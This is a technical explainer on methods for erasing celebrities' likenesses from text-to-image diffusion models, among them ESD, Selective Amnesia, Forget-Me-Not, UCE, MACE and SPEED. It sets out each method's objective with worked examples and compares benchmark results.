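The goal also favours pictures without people. Suppose the caption "Brad Pitt" has a probability of 0.9 given a picture of him, 0.01 given a portrait of another man and 0.0001 given a landscape. With $\eta=1$, the division multiplies the weights of these pictures by about 1.1, 100 and 10,000. The landscape's multiplier is 100 times that of the other man's portrait, although most people would rather see the portrait. The starting point, $P_{\theta^*}(x)$, doesn't favour people either, since it covers whatever the model draws without a caption.

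The timing of ESD's training probably makes this worse. Lu and colleagues point out that ESD trains equally on all timesteps, including the early ones, when a face is only beginning to form. At that stage the name mainly adds a person, so subtracting its effect removes the person. Most images still contain a face, perhaps because the rest of the prompt often implies one, as "in a tuxedo" does in "Brad Pitt in a tuxedo."

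In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) tried a cruder way of pushing the model away from a concept. They trained the model to increase its ordinary loss on pictures of the concept, which meant predicting the noise added to those pictures badly. The images became noisier as training went on, and images of related concepts got worse too. Few of the many ways to predict noise badly lead to a natural picture. ESD is more stable because the frozen copy supplies a definite target for every latent, but that target does not steer the model toward a generic person.

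### Selective Amnesia: a surrogate

Heng and Soh's method, Selective Amnesia, avoids the problem by training the model to generate something specific in the person's place, which they call a surrogate. For Brad Pitt they used either "a middle aged man" or "male clown", with equivalent surrogates for Angelina Jolie. The original model generated 1,000 pictures of the surrogate, and the trainable model then learned to produce such pictures when given the celebrity's name.

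They present the objective as a quantity to maximise. For a diffusion model, apart from constant factors, this amounts to minimising

$$L_{\text{SA}}=\mathbb{E}_{q}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2+\mathbb{E}_{r}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_r)\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on surrogate pictures ($q$), with the celebrity's name $c$ as the caption. The last term is the same loss on 5,000 pictures the original model generated from other prompts ($r$), with their own captions $c_r$. It trains the model to keep generating everything else.

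The middle term penalises changes to important weights. $F_i$, taken from a measure called Fisher information, is the average squared gradient of the model's training objective with respect to weight $i$, so it is large if a small change to that weight strongly affects the model. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If one weight has $F_i=10$ and another has 0.1, changing each by 0.1 adds $0.05\lambda$ to the penalty for the first but only $0.0005\lambda$ for the second. Training therefore mostly changes weights that matter little for other pictures.

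Heng and Soh first tried to lower the probability of the unwanted pictures directly. In a small model of handwritten digits, this failed to erase the digit 0 and spoiled the other digits. This happened because such models provide only a lower bound on a picture's probability, and lowering the bound doesn't necessarily lower the probability itself. Raising the bound for surrogate pictures, however, does raise their probability.

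They also proved that, if a model fits the surrogate perfectly, the original pictures become less probable the more the surrogate differs from them. In theory, then, using pictures of clowns as the surrogate erases Brad Pitt more thoroughly than using pictures of middle-aged men, since some of those men look a little like him.

After Selective Amnesia, the model still usually generated people. With the middle-aged surrogates, only 5.8% of the images for Pitt and 4.4% of those for Jolie had no detectable face, fewer than in the original model. But the faces were somewhat easier to recognise than those from ESD-x. Among images with a face, the GCD classifier gave Pitt an average probability of 0.075 after Selective Amnesia and 0.020 after ESD-x, compared with 0.606 in the original model. These averages combine a few high scores with many near zero. Heng and Soh looked at the five images that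 scored highest for Pitt and thought at most one could pass for him.

The method was slow. Erasing one celebrity took about 20 hours on four graphics processors, although the researchers expected similar results from about six hours on two.

### Ablating Concepts: an anchor

Kumari and colleagues redirect the erased concept to an anchor, which the user chooses. "Grumpy Cat", for instance, becomes "cat". For a celebrity the prompts might be "photo of Brad Pitt" and "photo of a person". If $c$ is the prompt with the erased name and $a$ is the prompt with the anchor, the main loss is

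$$L_{\text{AC}}=\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\lVert\mathrm{sg}\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,a)\bigr)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is a noisy version of a picture that the original model generated for the anchor, and $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the timestep. "sg" (stop gradient) means that training treats the anchor's prediction as fixed and moves the name's prediction towards it.

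If the model in the earlier one-number example predicts 0.35 for "a person", the target for "Brad Pitt" is also 0.35, whereas ESD would set it to −0.1. The model still removes noise as if the image showed a person, but no longer Pitt in particular.

Kumari and colleagues also tested a simpler version, essentially the first term of Selective Amnesia, which trains the model in the ordinary way on pictures of the anchor captioned with the erased name. It learned more slowly than the main version and gave equal or worse results. It can harm other concepts if nothing protects them. When *Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) retrained the name "Johnny Depp" on pictures from the prompt "a photo of man", details from those pictures began to appear in other concepts. Kumari and colleagues reduce this risk by adding the ordinary training loss on anchor pictures with their correct captions,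 but *All but One* found that the edit still leaked into nearby concepts.

Kumari and colleagues erased characters, artists' styles and memorised images, but didn't test whether a celebrity's face disappeared. Their closest test used the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", for which the original model copied a particular training image in 26.5% of its outputs and the edited model in none. The test measured only copying of that image, so a new picture of the same woman would have passed.

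Some of their other results matter for names. Training only the text embedding of the erased concept worked for the exact spelling, but small misspellings could still produce the concept. Training the cross-attention layers was more robust. After they erased Van Gogh, the model could still generate "The Starry Night" when prompted with its title. Naming a film role might likewise bring back an erased actor, as the Maleficent example suggests.

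### Forget-Me-Not: less attention to the name

Zhang and colleagues' method, Forget-Me-Not, doesn't specify a replacement at all. It takes a few pictures of the person, adds noise to them and passes them through the U-Net with a prompt containing the name. It then reduces the attention that the image pays to the name's tokens:

$$L_{\text{FMN}}=\sum_{l}\sum_{i\in N}\lVert A_{l,i}\rVert^2$$

$N$ is the set of positions that the name occupies in the prompt. $A_{l,i}$ is the attention map in cross-attention layer $l$ that gives the weight of token $i$ at every position in the image. The loss is zero when the name's tokens have zero weight everywhere in the image.

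Zhang and colleagues report that some concepts need only 35 updates, or about 30 seconds. Training the whole U-Net instead of just the cross-attention layers tended to ruin the model sooner, sometimes before it had forgotten the concept.

However, attention weights add up to 1, so any attention the name loses goes to other tokens, including later ones that also carry information about the name. Lu and colleagues criticise both Forget-Me-Not and ESD for overlooking these later tokens.

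The replacement depends on what else the prompt suggests. The original model almost always drew the actor Daniel Craig when prompted with "James Bond". After Zhang and colleagues weakened that link, it drew other Bond actors. This gave them the variety they wanted, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to stop a model from drawing real people, because it replaced one real person with another.

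Zhang and colleagues erased Elon Musk and Taylor Swift together, and noticed that pictures of Bill Gates changed slightly in pose and style. To measure forgetting, they searched for the input embedding that best reproduced a set of pictures of Musk, and compared it with the embedding of his name. After the erasure, the similarity fell from 0.943 to 0.848. His name had become a worse description of his pictures, but the model may still have been able to draw him from another input.

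### The 2023 methods as later baselines

The first results for ESD were promising, though none involved erasing a person's likeness. Thirteen participants rated how likely it was that a given artist had made an image, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating fell from 3.21 with the original model to 1.12 after ESD-x. With ESD-u, a classifier's accuracy on ten erased objects fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but its accuracy on objects that should have been preserved also fell, to 63.2%. Churches were the worst case, with 54.2% still recognisable, and ESD sometimes removed the crosses but left the buildings.

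Gandikota and colleagues claimed that even a user with access to the weights could not get around the erasure. Kumari and colleagues did not claim this for their method. Later in 2023, Pham and colleagues recovered erased concepts from all four methods.

Even without an attack, the methods did less well when Lu and colleagues tested them on up to 100 celebrities in 2024. ESD-x and ESD-u erased people effectively but produced fewer faces. Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts did well at preserving the celebrities they were meant to keep, largely because they erased so little. The test did not include Selective Amnesia.

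Rankings also vary greatly between tests. The table gives the average, in two tests of ten objects each, of the share of images in which a classifier still recognised the erased object.

| Model | Lu and colleagues | Pham and colleagues, before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98.63% | 77.9% |
| ESD | 26.93% (ESD-x), 18.27% (ESD-u) | 0.2% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 96.96% | 3.9% |
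| Ablating Concepts | 98.34% | 0.04% |
| Selective Amnesia | Not tested | 10.6% |

Ablating Concepts did almost nothing in one test and was the most effective method in the other. Lu and colleagues erased broad classes such as cats and airplanes, while Pham and colleagues erased narrower ones such as French horns and golf balls. The two groups also used different classifiers and ran the methods separately. It isn't clear which difference matters most, but a baseline's weak result may partly reflect how another group set it up.

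More recent papers use ESD mainly as a method to improve on. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that ESD preserved other objects well but had the weakest erasure in its comparison, and again failed to erase churches. *CRCE* starts from ESD and criticises it for ignoring how concepts are related. For celebrities, missing faces remained a problem. In 2026, Farashah and colleagues measured face ratios for ESD similar to the 65.3% and 67.4% that Heng and Soh's figures imply for ESD-x in 2023.

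## Erasure by a direct edit of attention weights: Unified Concept Editing

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights gradually, over dozens or thousands of updates. In *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), some of the researchers behind ESD instead calculate the new weights in one step. They used Unified Concept Editing (UCE) to erase objects and artists' styles, to reduce nudity, and to make pictures of professions such as "doctor" less biased. They didn't test it on celebrities, but later researchers did.

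### The weights as a lookup table

UCE edits only $W_K$ and $W_V$, the cross-attention matrices for keys and values. Each works a little like a lookup table that takes a word's embedding $c$ and returns the word's entry, $Wc$. In $W_V$, the entry holds the word's visual features. To erase a name, UCE rewrites its entries to match those of an anchor such as "a person".

A matrix uses the same numbers to produce the output for every word, unlike a table with a separate cell for each, so changing the output for one name can change it for others. UCE therefore finds the matrix that comes closest to producing new outputs for the erased names while keeping the outputs for the retained names unchanged.

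### The objective and its solution

Let $E$ be the set of erased names and $P$ the set of retained ones. UCE minimises

$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert_2^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2$$

Here $W_{\text{old}}$ is the original matrix, $W$ is the edited one, and $v_i^*=W_{\text{old}}c_i^*$ is the original output for the anchor $c_i^*$. The first sum penalises the difference between each erased name's output and its anchor's original output, and the second penalises any change in the outputs for the retained names.

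This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to points, so it has an exact solution. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_{i\in E}(Wc_i-v_i^*)c_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}(Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}c_j)c_j^\top=0$$

Moving the terms without $W$ to the right gives

$$W\Bigl(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^\top\Bigr)=\sum_{i\in E}v_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}W_{\text{old}}c_jc_j^\top$$

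If $N$ stands for the sum in the large brackets, the solution is

$$W=\Bigl(\sum_{i\in E}v_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}W_{\text{old}}c_jc_j^\top\Bigr)N^{-1}$$

The first sum writes the new entries, pairing each erased name with its anchor's output. The second copies the old entries of the retained names. Multiplying by $N^{-1}$ corrects for overlap between the embeddings. If the embeddings all had length 1 and were perpendicular to each other, there would be no overlap, and every name would get exactly the output listed for it.

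$N$ has an inverse only if the listed embeddings span the embedding space. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 that space has 768 dimensions, so a list of 100 or 200 names can't span it. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add one artificial retained concept for each dimension. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a method based on UCE, includes this safeguard as a third term in the objective, which also helps preserve other concepts.

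UCE reduces to an earlier method called TIME, from *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), when $P$ contains only these artificial concepts. TIME changes a model's default assumptions, for example by making "a pack of roses" produce blue roses. It protects all directions equally, so editing "doctor" to produce more women might also affect "teacher". UCE instead lets the developer name the concepts to protect.

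### Three names in two dimensions

A small example shows how the edit can affect other people. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that $W_{\text{old}}$ is the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. The erased name is $(1,0)$ and its new output is $(0,1)$. The retained names are $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and all three demands have equal weight. The sums are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0.96\\0.96&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.96\\1.96&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad N=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.96\\0.96&1\end{pmatrix}$$

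and the edited matrix is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.96\\1.96&1\end{pmatrix}N^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.073&0.890\\0.927&0.110\end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| Erased name | (1, 0) | (0.07, 0.93) |
| First retained name | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.59, 0.81) |
| Second retained name | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.76, 0.64) |

The erased name's output moves 93% of the way to its target. But each of the two retained names ends up close to the other's original output, so if these were real people, the model would have nearly swapped their faces.

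A 2 × 2 matrix can satisfy two independent conditions exactly, but this list sets three. Removing the second retained name from the list would allow an exact fit for the other two, but the removed name's output would then move to $(1.07,0.33)$, three times as far as when it was on the list. An exact fit for the listed names therefore doesn't guarantee that the edit leaves the outputs for unlisted people unchanged.

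In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a proof about UCE explains the size of these shifts. When UCE erases a single name $c$, the output for any other input $p$ changes by

$$(W-W_{\text{old}})\,p=(v^*-W_{\text{old}}c)\,(c^\top N^{-1}p)$$

The first bracket is the step from the erased name's old output to the anchor's. The second is a number that measures the overlap between $p$ and the erased name after the correction by $N^{-1}$. It is 0.927 for the erased name, 0.208 for the first retained name and −0.156 for the second, whose output therefore moves the opposite way. The first retained name is more similar to the erased one, and its output moves further than the second's.

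In this example, giving the retained names more weight to protect them weakens the edit without making it more selective. Multiplying their weight by ten reduces their shifts by about 40%, but it also reduces the erased name's shift by the same proportion, leaving that name at $(0.44,0.56)$.

### Similar names and long lists

Names that share a word, such as "Bill Clinton" and "Bill Murray", probably have overlapping embeddings. The people also share many visual features. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes celebrity erasure as hard because all identities depend on the same general knowledge of faces.

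With several erased names, the total shift of a retained name is the sum of the shifts from each edit:

$$(W-W_{\text{old}})\,p=\sum_{i\in E}(v_i^*-W_{\text{old}}c_i)\,(c_i^\top N^{-1}p)$$

Some of these shifts may cancel out. But if 100 names are mapped to "a person", many of the steps probably point in similar directions, so small shifts can add up. If each edit moved a retained name 1% as far as it moved the erased name, 100 edits in similar directions could move the retained name as far as an erased one.

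Gandikota and colleagues tested long lists with 1,000 artists, erasing some and retaining the rest. They then generated images from ordinary captions that had nothing to do with the artists:

| Artists erased | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

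The model still worked adequately with 100 artists erased, but not with 500. The number of retained artists fell as the number of erased ones rose, so the table can't separate the effect of erasing more artists from the effect of retaining fewer. Another test kept the number of erased artists at 10 and varied the number retained. Artists on neither list stayed almost unchanged only when at least 500 were retained.

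Shorter lists of retained names may explain why others got worse results with UCE. When Lu and colleagues used it to erase 100 artists, with only 100 others to retain, FID rose to 77.72, compared with 15.09 in the table. With celebrities, they found that UCE's Acc_s fell rapidly once it had erased more than ten people. Some later methods avoid this kind of damage by allowing only changes that don't affect the retained embeddings.

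The size of a shift is still an imperfect guide to its effect on the image. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) measured changes in the outputs of $W_V$ as several methods erased 100 celebrities one after another. UCE produced far worse images than the paper's own method, CEASE, even though it changed the outputs for ordinary captions slightly less. However, it changed the output for the shared anchor about a thousand times as much as CEASE did.

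The two-dimensional example has the same problem. The anchor's embedding is $(0,1)$, and after the edit its output is $(0.89,0.11)$, close to the erased person's old output. A prompt for "a person" would now produce something like the face the edit was supposed to remove. Adding the anchor to the retained list would reduce this shift, but the erased name's output would then reach only $(0.35,0.65)$.

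### Choosing the anchor

For artists, Gandikota and colleagues used the anchor "art". For nudity they used empty text, which makes the model treat the word as it treats an empty prompt. With a celebrity, empty text removes the instruction to draw a person along with the identity, although other words such as "portrait" may still imply one. The anchor "a person" keeps that instruction, which probably helps explain why Farashah and colleagues found far more faces with UCE than with ESD. "Person" remains a common anchor for celebrities, for example in *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026).

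The choice of anchor also affects other names, because a retained name's output shifts in proportion to the distance between the erased name's output and the anchor's. In the example, changing the new output from $(0,1)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$ would halve that distance and the shifts of both retained names. "A celebrity" might be closer to a famous name than "a person" is, and so cause less damage. But it might also lead the model to draw some other famous person, or leave more of the original likeness.

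*SELECT* (2025) used the benchmark of 200 people to test whether each celebrity should have a separate anchor. It compared individually chosen anchors with "a person" and empty text in two later erasure methods. In both methods, individual anchors removed the erased people more thoroughly than "a person" did. H_c rose from 81.99% to 87.99% in SPEED, which also edits the weights directly. In Mass Concept Erasure, the method of Lu and colleagues, H_c fell slightly from 87.30% to 86.33% because the retained people became harder to recognise. The best anchor therefore depends on the method, and neither result comes from UCE.

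### Seconds instead of hours

UCE's inputs are the embeddings of the listed names and the existing weights. It needs no pictures of the person, generated images or gradient descent. Every cross-attention layer receives the same embeddings, so the developer can calculate $N^{-1}$ once and use it throughout the U-Net.

Gandikota and colleagues report that a UCE edit takes less than a minute. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured a few seconds on one consumer graphics card, where ESD and other iterative methods took minutes or hours. Forget-Me-Not can also be fast, but UCE can handle a hundred names in a single calculation. If another person asks to be removed, the developer can add the name to the list and repeat the calculation from the original weights.

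Despite its speed, UCE erased objects more thoroughly than ESD-u in the first tests. The researchers erased ten objects, each from a separate copy of the model, and a classifier still recognised the erased object in 2.6% of UCE's images, compared with 12.6% of ESD-u's. The classifier's accuracy on UCE's images of the other objects was 79.8%, slightly above the 78.2% for the unedited model, even though the researchers had not listed any objects to retain.

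Zhang, Cheng and colleagues got worse results for UCE on the same ten objects. UCE and ESD erased about equally well, leaving 7.8% and 7.2% of images of the erased objects recognisable. UCE still did much less damage to other objects, lowering accuracy on them by 6.7 percentage points, compared with 19.5 for ESD.

The same calculation works on other kinds of image generator. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE suits any model whose cross-attention uses matrices like $W_K$ and $W_V$. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues applied it to the layers in FLUX that first turn words into embeddings. On average, the share of images in which the erased object was recognisable fell from 90.6% to 23.9%, but churches, gas pumps and golf balls remained recognisable in more than 60% of images.

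### What the edit leaves in place

A name usually has several tokens, and UCE matches only the last one to the last token of the anchor. This failed for "golf ball", which remained recognisable in 56% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues had chosen "sphere" as the anchor, so the edit in effect changed the prompt to "golf sphere", and the model still generated golf balls. "Cassette player" had a similar problem. Editing every token of the phrase reduced the figure to 2% in one of these two cases.

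Surnames are probably easier, because the embedding of "Pitt" in "Brad Pitt" already contains information about "Brad". A name with a more distinctive first part, such as "Oprah Winfrey", might be harder. Lu and colleagues also criticize UCE, among other methods, for overlooking the prompt's other tokens.

In practice, though, UCE can suppress names thoroughly. When Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities in *Unstable Unlearning*, GCD recognised them in only 0.1% of UCE's images, and fine-tuning on other celebrities raised this only to 0.4%. This may be because the embeddings of later tokens overlap with that of the name, so the edit changes those tokens' outputs too. The overlap that harms retained people would then help to erase the intended ones. General damage to the model's faces could also lower the recognition rate.

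The text encoder is unchanged, so it still gives "Brad Pitt" the same embedding. The autoencoder and the U-Net's other layers, including self-attention, also keep their original weights and can still produce content that the prompt doesn't name. In a test with risky prompts, many of which don't mention nudity, UCE reduced nudity by 49%, while ESD-u, which changes the layers outside cross-attention, reduced it by 64%.

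Even the edited matrices may still produce the old output from a different input. In the two-dimensional example, the erased name no longer gives $(1,0)$, but the input $(-0.13,1.13)$ does. The example doesn't prove that such an input exists for a real model, which has many cross-attention layers, because one input would have to produce suitable outputs in all of them at once. Pham and colleagues searched for such inputs and recovered erased concepts from models edited with UCE.

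## Erasing a hundred people and sparing the rest: Mass Concept Erasure and later methods

A company that wants to protect public figures will soon have a long list of names, and many people on it will share a first name or surname with somebody who isn't on it. Lu and colleagues designed Mass Concept Erasure (MACE) for lists of up to 100 people. It combines fine-tuning with closed-form edits like those in UCE, changes only the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, and needs no photographs of the people. Shared names make the task hard because MACE has to erase Bill Clinton, for example, while retaining Bill Murray.

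A token's embedding depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the word "Bill" has the same embedding in "a portrait of Bill Clinton" and "a portrait of Bill Murray". An edit to $W_K$ or $W_V$ therefore cannot treat the two Bills differently. Only the embeddings of the surnames and the tokens after them distinguish the two men.

### Removing traces from the surrounding words

MACE's first stage deals with the tokens after a name, which also carry information about the person. In "Bill Clinton in an official photo", these are the words "in an official photo" and the end tokens. For each one, let $u_i$ be its embedding in the prompt with Clinton's name, and $u_i^*$ the embedding of the same word when "a person" replaces the name. The edited matrix $W'$ minimises

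$$\sum_i\lVert W'u_i-W_{\text{old}}u_i^*\rVert_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_j\lVert W'p_j-W_{\text{old}}p_j\rVert_2^2$$

The first sum makes the model treat "photo" after "Bill Clinton" like "photo" after "a person". The second, weighted by $\lambda_1$, keeps the outputs for the embeddings $p_j$ close to what they were. These embeddings come from ordinary captions and from the names of the retained celebrities. The names have a separate weight, which Lu and colleagues raised from 0.8 when erasing one person to 20 when erasing 100. The objective has the same form as UCE's, so the same calculation solves it.

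Words before the name have identical embeddings in both prompts, so the first sum does not require any change to them. The sum also leaves out the name's own tokens, to avoid degrading images of other people whose names share a word with Clinton's.

### One LoRA per person

The second stage weakens the name itself. For each person, the unedited model generates eight pictures, and a segmentation tool called Grounded-SAM marks the part of each picture that shows the person. Training adds noise to a picture, passes it through the U-Net and penalises the attention that this part of the picture pays to the name:

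$$L=\sum_{i\in S}\sum_l\lVert A_{t,l}^{i}\odot M\rVert_F^2$$

Here $S$ is the set of positions of the name's tokens, and $A_{t,l}^{i}$ is the attention map for token $i$ in layer $l$ at timestep $t$. The mask $M$ is 1 on the person and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose an attention map has four positions with weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first two lie on Clinton. The loss is $0.09+0.04=0.13$. Forget-Me-Not, a 2023 method that also reduces attention to a name, has no mask, so it would include the background and give 0.15. It also has a second weakness, because the attention taken from the name goes to later tokens, which still carry the face. MACE's first stage has already redirected those tokens to "a person".

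Each person gets a separate LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible. Lu and colleagues had found that training one set of weights to erase many people gave poor results. When people are erased together, the erasures interfere with each other, and when they are erased one after another, later updates can overwrite earlier ones.

### Training on later steps

A portrait of Bill Clinton and one of Bill Murray begin as the same kind of vague face. If training changes the model's response at that stage, it may affect every Bill. Lu and colleagues therefore do not draw the timesteps for LoRA training evenly. They use the distribution

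$$\xi(t)=\frac1Z\bigl(\sigma(\gamma(t-t_1))-\sigma(\gamma(t-t_2))\bigr)$$

with $t_1=200$, $t_2=400$ and $\gamma=0.05$. Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The part in brackets is 0.99 at timestep 300, 0.5 at 200 and 400, and less than 0.01 at 100 and 500. Stable Diffusion has 1,000 timesteps and generates from high to low, so about 86% of the training falls in a window well after the halfway point.

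This seems to conflict with Yi and colleagues' finding that removing the prompt for the last 20 of 50 steps barely changed their images. Those steps cover roughly the timesteps below 400, where most of MACE's training happens. The edit probably also acts outside that range. $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the same at every step, so the edited matrices are already in use while the face is forming. The sampling determines which noise levels shape the LoRA, but it can't guarantee that the early steps stay unaffected.

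### Merging a hundred LoRAs

The model now has 100 LoRAs, each trained alone. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

$$\hat W=W'+\sum_{i=1}^{q}\omega_i\,\Delta W_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{q}\omega_i=1$$

$\Delta W_i$ is the LoRA for person $i$, $q$ is the number of people and $\omega_i$ is a weight. With 100 equal weights, each LoRA has a hundredth of its original strength, so the part of the change specific to Clinton almost disappears. But if all the LoRAs contain a common part, such as a weaker response to any famous name, the hundred reduced copies of it add up to full strength, which would erase everyone, including Murray.

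MACE instead calculates a new matrix $W^*$ that imitates each LoRA only for the person it belongs to:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{q}\sum_j\lVert W^*c_{ij}-(W'+\Delta W_i)\,c_{ij}\rVert_2^2+\lambda_2\sum_j\lVert W^*p_j-W_{\text{old}}\,p_j\rVert_2^2$$

The $c_{ij}$ are embeddings from prompts that name person $i$. The merged matrix should return what Clinton's own LoRA would return for his embeddings, and what the unedited model returned for Murray's. The second sum uses $W_{\text{old}}$ rather than $W'$, so this stage can also repair some of the damage that the first stage did to retained people. This is another least-squares problem with an exact solution. The merged matrices replace the old ones, so the final model has no extra parts.

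### What each stage contributes

Lu and colleagues tested incomplete versions of MACE by erasing all 100 people:

| Version | Acc_e | Acc_s | H_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.48% | 93.88% | 6.79% |
| First stage only | 67.79% | 85.05% | 46.72% |
| With LoRAs, weighted sum | 0.08% | 32.16% | 48.66% |
| With LoRAs, closed-form merging | 18.70% | 61.78% | 70.21% |
| Full method, with training on later steps | 4.31% | 84.56% | 89.78% |

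The first stage alone erases too little, while the weighted sum degrades images of the retained people, as expected from the argument about common parts. Closed-form merging nearly doubles the recognition of retained people, but the model again generates some of the erased faces.

Training on later steps then improves both figures, which is unusual in this field. Lu and colleagues attribute the better erasure to more concentrated training, since each LoRA gets only 50 updates. They add that the benefit is small for short lists or for names that share no words. Every version in the table includes the first stage, so the test doesn't show how much worse the LoRAs would do without it.

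They also trained LoRAs for only one of the two matrices. Training only $W_K$ gave an H_c of 83.77%. Training only $W_V$ for the same 50 updates removed almost every targeted face, but recognition of retained people fell to 38.65%. With a single update, the $W_V$ version reached an H_c of 83.48%. One update can't change a LoRA much, so the closed-form stages probably account for much of that version's performance.

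Even with the full method, GCD recognises retained people about a tenth less often than before the edit, and H_c falls as the number of people erased grows from 10 to 100. Lu and colleagues expect this to be a limitation when erasing thousands of people.

### UCE and ESD on the same task

In tests by Lu and colleagues, UCE degraded images of the people it was meant to keep. When it erased more than ten names, it also degraded ordinary pictures. ESD often produced images with no face. Lu and colleagues showed these results as graphs, so the clearest numbers come from later comparisons.

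Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, compared UCE and MACE with their own method, also called SPEED. Each cell gives Acc_e followed by Acc_s:

| Method | 10 erased | 50 erased | 100 erased | Time for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 91.99% / 89.66% | 93.08% / 89.66% | 90.18% / 89.66% | – |
| UCE | 0.20% / 71.19% | 0.00% / 31.94% | 0.00% / 20.92% | 2.1 seconds |
| MACE | 1.62% / 87.73% | 3.41% / 84.31% | 4.80% / 80.20% | 1,736 seconds |
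| SPEED | 1.81% / 89.09% | 3.46% / 88.48% | 5.87% / 85.54% | 5.0 seconds |

UCE's perfect erasure means little here because the edited model could hardly draw anyone. Its CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 26.53 to 13.49, so its pictures barely matched the captions.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, followed the same set-up and also included ESD. With 100 people erased, they report:

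| Method | Acc_e | Acc_s | H_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.17% | 97.51% | 1.65% |
| ESD | 18.84% | 24.16% | 37.24% |
| UCE | 58.67% | 76.79% | 53.74% |
| MACE | 8.02% | 91.60% | 91.79% |
| SPEED | 5.21% | 92.67% | 93.72% |
| Orthogonal Concept Erasure | 3.44% | 94.42% | 95.48% |

ESD damaged other people from the start: with only ten erased, GCD recognised the retained people in 34.86% of images.

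The results for UCE contradict each other. In one comparison it erased everyone it was meant to but ruined the images of retained people, and in the other it left most of the erased people recognisable. UCE balances two competing sums, so a different weighting or list of retained concepts could produce either result. Both comparisons support the conclusion that UCE can't erase 100 people and spare the rest, but they don't establish which of the two it fails to do.

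The number of images also limits how much these figures can show. Both groups generated 500 images of erased people and 500 of retained people, so SPEED and Orthogonal Concept Erasure differ by about nine images on each measure, which could be chance. Some of the percentages can't come from exactly 500 images, since 5.87% of 500 is 29.35. The researchers probably left out pictures in which GCD found no face. If so, a badly damaged model's score may depend on only a few faces. Neither group lists the face ratio beside its scores.

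### SPEED: edits in directions that retained names don't use

UCE and MACE penalise changes to retained names, but the best compromise usually still changes them a little. Li and colleagues turn the penalty into a constraint. Let the columns of $C_1$, $C_*$ and $C_0$ be the embeddings of the erased names, their anchors and the retained names. SPEED looks for a change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert(W+\Delta P)C_1-WC_*\rVert_F^2+\lVert\Delta P\rVert_F^2,\qquad\text{where } PC_0=0$$

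$P$ is a projection that removes the part of an embedding that lies in the directions used by the retained names, so the change $\Delta P$ has no effect on those names, whatever $\Delta$ is. The directions that remain form the null space of the retained list. The second term limits the size of the change.

In the two-dimensional example from the discussion of UCE, the erased name was $(1,0)$ and the first retained name was $(0.8,0.6)$. The direction $(0.6,-0.8)$ is perpendicular to the retained name, because $0.8\times0.6-0.6\times0.8=0$. The erased name has a component of 0.6 in that direction, so an edit can use it to redirect the erased name without moving the retained one. If the second retained name, $(0.6,0.8)$, must also stay fixed, no edit is possible, because no direction in two dimensions is perpendicular to both retained names.

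The embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions, so 100 retained names leave at least 668 free directions. A longer list that includes objects and styles as well as people leaves fewer. An editor then has to treat some directions as free even though the retained concepts use them slightly, and the edit damages those concepts again. Protecting too few concepts is also harmful, because the constraint doesn't protect names that aren't on the list.

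Li and colleagues deal with this by choosing carefully what to protect:

- They first calculate an edit with no protection at all and measure how far it would move each retained concept. Only concepts that move more than average stay on the list, since the others would use up directions for little benefit.
- They then add slightly altered copies of the remaining embeddings. The alterations lie in the directions to which $W$ responds least, so that each copy still means nearly the same to the model.
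- They also require that the outputs for the start token and the empty caption stay exactly the same. Every prompt contains the start token, and classifier-free guidance uses the empty caption at every step.

They tested these parts by erasing Van Gogh's style rather than a person. Damage to four other artists' styles, measured by FID, fell from 50.43 with the basic constraint to 29.35 with all three additions. The filter in the first step made the largest difference.

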